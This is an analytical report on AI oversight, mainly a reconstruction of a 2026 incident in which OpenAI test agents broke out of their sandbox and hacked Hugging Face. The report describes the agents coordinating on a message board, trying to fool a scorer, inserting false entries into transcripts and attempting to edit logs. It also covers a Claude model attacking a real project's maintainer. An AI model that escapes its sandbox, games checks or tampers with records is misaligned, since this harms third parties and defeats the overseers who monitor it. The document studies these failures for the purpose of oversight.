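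Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, to destroy, alter or falsify a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. This applies to private companies too, so Anthropic was already subject to it. A listing makes an SEC investigation more likely, so it gives staff more reason to think before deleting something. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and a company that deletes transcripts every 30 days under an ordinary schedule does not commit this crime. The duty to archive staff messages, which led to the fines on banks, applies to firms in the securities and derivatives business, so a listing does not impose it.

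### Contemporaneous records and resident inspectors

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight starts too late without independent verification and records made at the time of the event. Anthropic's experience supports this argument. It could investigate its models' January 2026 break-in months later because it had kept the transcripts. A duty to preserve evidence that began only when a company discovered an incident would not have saved them, so the law would also need to set a minimum period for keeping ordinary records, perhaps a year for the logs of internal agents and longer for the file on each release.

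Storage would cost little. Anthropic's agents took about a billion actions in August 2026. If a full record of each action took up 20 kilobytes, a year of records at that rate would fill 240 terabytes. At $90 for a two-terabyte drive, the drives for one copy would cost about $11,000. Protecting the records, searching them and removing private material would cost far more, but even $1 million a year would be small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

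Security is a better objection, since a thief could steal any record a company keeps, or a court could order the company to disclose it, as happened with ChatGPT conversations. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring companies to keep only records of internal agents, safety tests and release decisions. Companies could then delete most customer chats on their normal schedules. They could also keep the records themselves and give the regulator only the hashes, so a break-in at the regulator would reveal almost nothing.

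Resident inspectors would make the regulator less dependent on what a company decides to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and they can enter most areas without an appointment. An inspector at an AI company could attend a release meeting, see an alert before anyone summarized it, and ask the company to keep a log that was about to be deleted. Reading sensitive files on site is also safer than sending them to several state agencies.

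Inspectors stationed at a company can still miss problems if they rely on reports that management prepares. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades run from London, although dozens of federal examiners worked on site at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of some of the routine reports that the examiners relied on. Inspectors at an AI company would need their own access to the logs and the skill to read them. AI companies would be competing to hire the same people at much higher pay. Inspectors would also need to rotate, because those who stay for years may come to share the company's point of view.

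Additional rules can also increase paperwork without improving safety. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that a developer satisfies New York's law equally well whether it uses rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants". It also argues that penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to promise little. Illinois's audits have the same weakness, because a company can comply fully with an undemanding framework. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company gains nothing by assessing less. To limit the burden during an emergency, they would accept a brief notice at first and a full report after the incident.

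A duty to preserve raw records is harder to satisfy with mere paperwork than a duty to write another report, as long as the auditor chooses which records to open. The case for requiring companies to preserve these records is therefore stronger than the case for resident inspectors, who are expensive, hard to recruit, and of little use if the company has already deleted the records they need.

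## Reconstructing an incident from its records: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had kept most of the agents' transcripts and messages, and it let three outside investigators read them. The case is the most detailed example so far of what people can learn or miss when they use a developer's records to study a serious incident.

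The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI ran them without direct internet access and without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other on a server meant only to supply them with software, and some found a way through the same server to the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Using these credentials and some flaws in Hugging Face's software, agents ran commands on 41 of its machines between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

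About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Each company had part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's software server.

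### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had signs of trouble for almost two months before it made this connection.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool reported that something was scanning the internal network | Incident responders and on-call staff | They traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
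| 4–5 July | The software server failed under heavy use by agents | Incident responders | They found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity linked to the server | Incident responders | They stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

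The responders on 27 June knew that agents had turned the server into a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know in early July about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

The July repairs also addressed the problem only as a server fault. They closed one route to the internet but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for routes. OpenAI allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, and just after midnight (UTC) agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

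At the time of the incident, OpenAI's monitoring focused on its staff's coding agents and much less on research tests like these. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but an incident is easier to catch when the system's designers already know what happened. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

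On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right source and let the run continue, so better detection would not have been enough. Under a new rule that addresses this failure more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the June run continue, or said who approved the 7 July restart and what that person knew. An investigator would want the June incident ticket and a list of the people who viewed it before the restart.

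The response on 19 July was faster, but more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account of the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, interviewed nine researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 in free API credits, mostly to have AI read the material.

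They had planned only one visit. Each time, they worked with a larger share of the records.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board data available |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries |

The 1.2 million entries contained just over 70,000 separate messages and files. Agents could post only short pieces of text, so they split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators wrote search patterns to put the files back together and to sort the other messages into types, such as questions, results and instructions to wait.

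The messages were hard to understand on their own because many were strings of abbreviations, so the investigators needed the transcripts to learn what each writer had meant and what readers did next. They also needed to know whether relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and agents that had contributed in other ways might not have shown those signs.

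To estimate how much of the relevant activity the 285 transcripts contained, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for where each one was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

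OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected them with a simpler search, for any ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The investigators drew another 100 messages and got a very different result:

- They found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages.
- They attributed six more to an agent in the collection but could not find the action, in most cases because part of the transcript was missing.
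- They could not trace one.

METR concluded that its collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and slightly over 90% of the activity itself. These figures are rough because they rest on a sample of 100 messages. If 93 of the 100 have a matching action, the true share could be between about 86% and 97%. The test took little work, and without it nobody could have known that the earlier collection lacked most of the evidence. Any auditor who receives a selection of files could run the same test if they have a second record to compare the files with.

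### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for the steps in between. That made it hard to tell which agent had discovered something and which had copied it. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

The investigators estimated when steps occurred from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance because it had checked the date on its computer. They assumed that the steps between two such moments took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 11:00 at step 260, they would date step 230 to 10:30.

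To test the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, repeating this about 139,000 times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were off by at most a few minutes.

The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, and times within a cluster are easy to estimate. Near the start or end of a run, or in long stretches without a clock, an estimate could be off by hours, and the worst in the test was off by about nine. The estimates are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face during the morning of 11 July, but may not be accurate enough to show which of two agents had an idea first.

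### What the record lacked

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some broke off early, and others had gaps where the agent's computing environment had restarted and returned to an earlier state. METR estimated that restarts removed 3–4% of activity after agents had joined the board. It also found weak evidence that agents' own hacking had caused some of the restarts. If so, the missing parts may include proportionally more misconduct than the rest.

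The investigators did not have the messages from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that rebuilding the server had erased the earlier message board, and they saw only one transcript from that period. OpenAI says in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline. If the messages are in that storage, a later investigator could still read them.

Agents had also altered some of the evidence, and at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained false entries about what the agent had done. The false entries METR found were only small, obvious tests, and it found no case in which an agent erased its past actions. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed at least one case it knew about from other evidence.

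OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements could both be true if the graders and monitors read a different log. In that case, the investigators should have received that log too, and comparing it with the transcripts would have exposed every false entry.

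The agents also had a motive to alter the message board. They gained administrator rights over the server on 13 July and again on 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR found failed attempts to delete or edit messages but no successful ones. It thinks significant changes are unlikely but could not rule them out, because it had no transcripts from the later period. A tamper-evident log with its latest hash stored elsewhere would have shown whether the messages had been changed.

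### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers that they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, but the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task within hours of setting up the board.

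No such check existed. OpenAI's scorer looked only at the answer, so the agents could have submitted theirs and passed.

METR's evidence is the agents' chain of thought. METR used AI to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their reasons for joining. The labels showed 97 agents interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or past attempts were for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to separate. The evidence therefore favours METR's account but does not rule out OpenAI's.

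The difference matters for prevention. If agents break in only to get answers, a developer can keep the answers somewhere safer. An agent that already has the answer and breaks into another company to make its cheating look honest is a more serious problem, because it is trying to defeat the check for cheating.

The chain of thought also showed that many agents knew the attack went beyond their task. One search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Hugging Face's own reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. That is good evidence of what the agents did there, but Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed what they knew or considered.

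### When AI reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was five million, a person reading at normal speed would need about 250 hours for one transcript and more than 300,000 hours for all 1,300. By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough for AI to read the whole collection in about 16 minutes.

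The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of this work. It searched the full collection twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. It explained the context of each relevant passage and scored its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-scoring passages and some random ones, and wrote reports. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only a selection themselves.

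They caught several errors:

- One AI agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception overlooked the altered transcripts completely. The investigators discovered them only on the last visit.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

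GPT-5.6 Sol had a more basic conflict of interest because it had taken part in the attack, producing 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the broader set. METR did not notice the model lying about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also worried that reading about agents that worked together against the rules could make the model more likely to do the same.

A model from another developer would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers would have solved both problems, though it would probably have analyzed the transcripts less well. At the least, two unrelated models could analyze the same sample, and people could review every passage where the results differ.

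The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody could have read this material in six days without AI. Their most reliable findings are those they could check against something else, such as the number of messages, the traced sample and the estimated times. Their findings about motives and deception depend much more on the AI readers' judgement.

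### What a clean sample can show

An investigator who can't read everything may take a random sample instead. If a fraction p of the items are bad, the chance that a sample of n items contains none of them is:

(1 − p)^n

For example, if 1% of transcripts contain serious misconduct, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Someone who reads 300 random transcripts and finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The same calculation gives these limits for other sample sizes:

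| Random transcripts read, all clean | Highest rate that remains plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,300 | 0.2% |

During the first visit, the AI readers checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for some behaviours. If they had found no sign of a behaviour in 10 transcripts, as many as a quarter of the agents could still have behaved that way.

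The formula works only if the sample is random and the records are intact. The investigators could have used a random sample of OpenAI's first 285 transcripts to draw conclusions about those 285, but not about the hundreds of agents that OpenAI's search had missed. If an agent has removed the evidence of its misconduct from a transcript, investigators won't find it by reading that transcript.

The reader also has to recognise misconduct. If an AI reader notices only half of the transcripts that contain misconduct, 300 clean results put the upper limit on the rate at about 2% instead of 1%.

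Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a behaviour is, but even a very low rate may not be reassuring, because one agent can start an attack. A single agent found the first flaw that exposed Hugging Face's internal data, and hundreds of others then joined in. A random sample of 300 transcripts out of 1,300 would have had a 77% chance of missing that agent.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the question about ExploitGym. It also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response to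 the warnings or its plans to prevent another incident.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators were free to describe the terms and the general scope. They stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The cuts they noted included information on how OpenAI had trained the research model.

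The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the places where they were unsure of the meaning. Readers can't check those paraphrases, which matters when the dispute is about what an agent intended.

OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged that some of their editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, but they stand by their conclusions.

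Critics objected to how much control OpenAI had over investigations of the incident. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Some commenters online went further and argued that a report could not be independent if the company could cut material from it.

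OpenAI's own report was criticized instead for its omissions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report leaves out the exact prompt the agents received. It also contains no code and none of the agents' real pre-attack messages that staff had shown at a conference in August, whereas Hugging Face had published specific code and evidence from its systems. METR's report partly fills the gap. It includes many of the agents' messages and explains that the agents were instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

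The investigators defend the arrangement by saying it gave them access while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI answered their questions, gave them more data when they asked and invited them back twice. The investigators think this sets a strong precedent, and that treating OpenAI more harshly might persuade the next company to keep outsiders away.

The return visits support this defence, since OpenAI could have stopped after the first one and published a report based on less than a third of the evidence. They also show how much the result depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators did not learn that agents had altered their transcripts until the last two days. Early voluntary access revealed more about the agents' behaviour than any regulator had managed to by then, but almost nothing about who at OpenAI had seen the warnings and why the tests continued, because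 the terms excluded those questions.

### METR's proposals for the next investigation

On 28 July, the day before the investigators arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. It wants companies to log every incident in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It also wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 such incidents at the major developers, so the proposal was a response to more than the events at OpenAI.

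METR's requests go well beyond what OpenAI granted:

| What METR says investigators may need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Transcripts with over 90% of the relevant activity, by the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Yes, with nine researchers in some depth |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the research model |
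| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | No |
| Experiments that remove part of the training data to see what changes | No |

The last three would help explain where the behaviour came from. OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. The training had rewarded some of these attempts. This explanation is convincing, but no outsider has checked it.

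A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower set of basic facts first. The OpenAI investigation fits that description. Later, in October, METR advised protecting the tools that record and monitor agents as carefully as any other critical security system, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Investigators who do not need permission

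State officials began using their own powers while METR was still editing its report. A coalition of Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence, according to Park of the news site Forkast. The Iowa Attorney General said the coalition believed that OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe posed an imminent risk to their states. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before OpenAI and METR published their reports (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

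California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under an agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the investigation he had opened by early September. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

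METR's terms left out the records needed to judge whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The state's lawyers will probably want the May observations, the June alert and the messages about restarting the tests. They can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce these records, and they can question under oath the people who wrote them.

OpenAI may still withhold some of its later analysis. It says outside lawyers took part in its response, along with experts hired to assist them, including the security company CrowdStrike. It could argue that legal privilege protects some of that work. OpenAI would find it much harder to claim privilege for the original alerts and tickets, which staff and software produced in the ordinary course of business.

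A lawsuit can also be slow. The first voluntary report appeared five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, while California's case may take years. If the case settles, most of the evidence could remain confidential.

### Replaying an incident

Records show what an agent did in one set of circumstances. Investigators can replay the incident to find out which of those circumstances mattered, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins. The UK AI Security Institute did the same after a July 2026 incident of its own. In a hacking test with internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

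To check whether the model attacked because it thought the project was part of the test, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for what it did, and the researchers could not have established this from the original transcript alone.

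METR could not run this kind of experiment on the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had encrypted the model and blocked even its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution in the first days, but in the longer term it prevents anyone from testing whether the agents would have stopped if, for example, their tasks had been possible or the message board had been empty.

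A replay of the Hugging Face attack would also be much harder to set up, because about 1,200 agents influenced one another over several days. Investigators could start with one agent at the point where it discovered the board, and vary what it found there. They would also have to watch for a problem in the institute's replay, where newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may therefore not carry over to real use.
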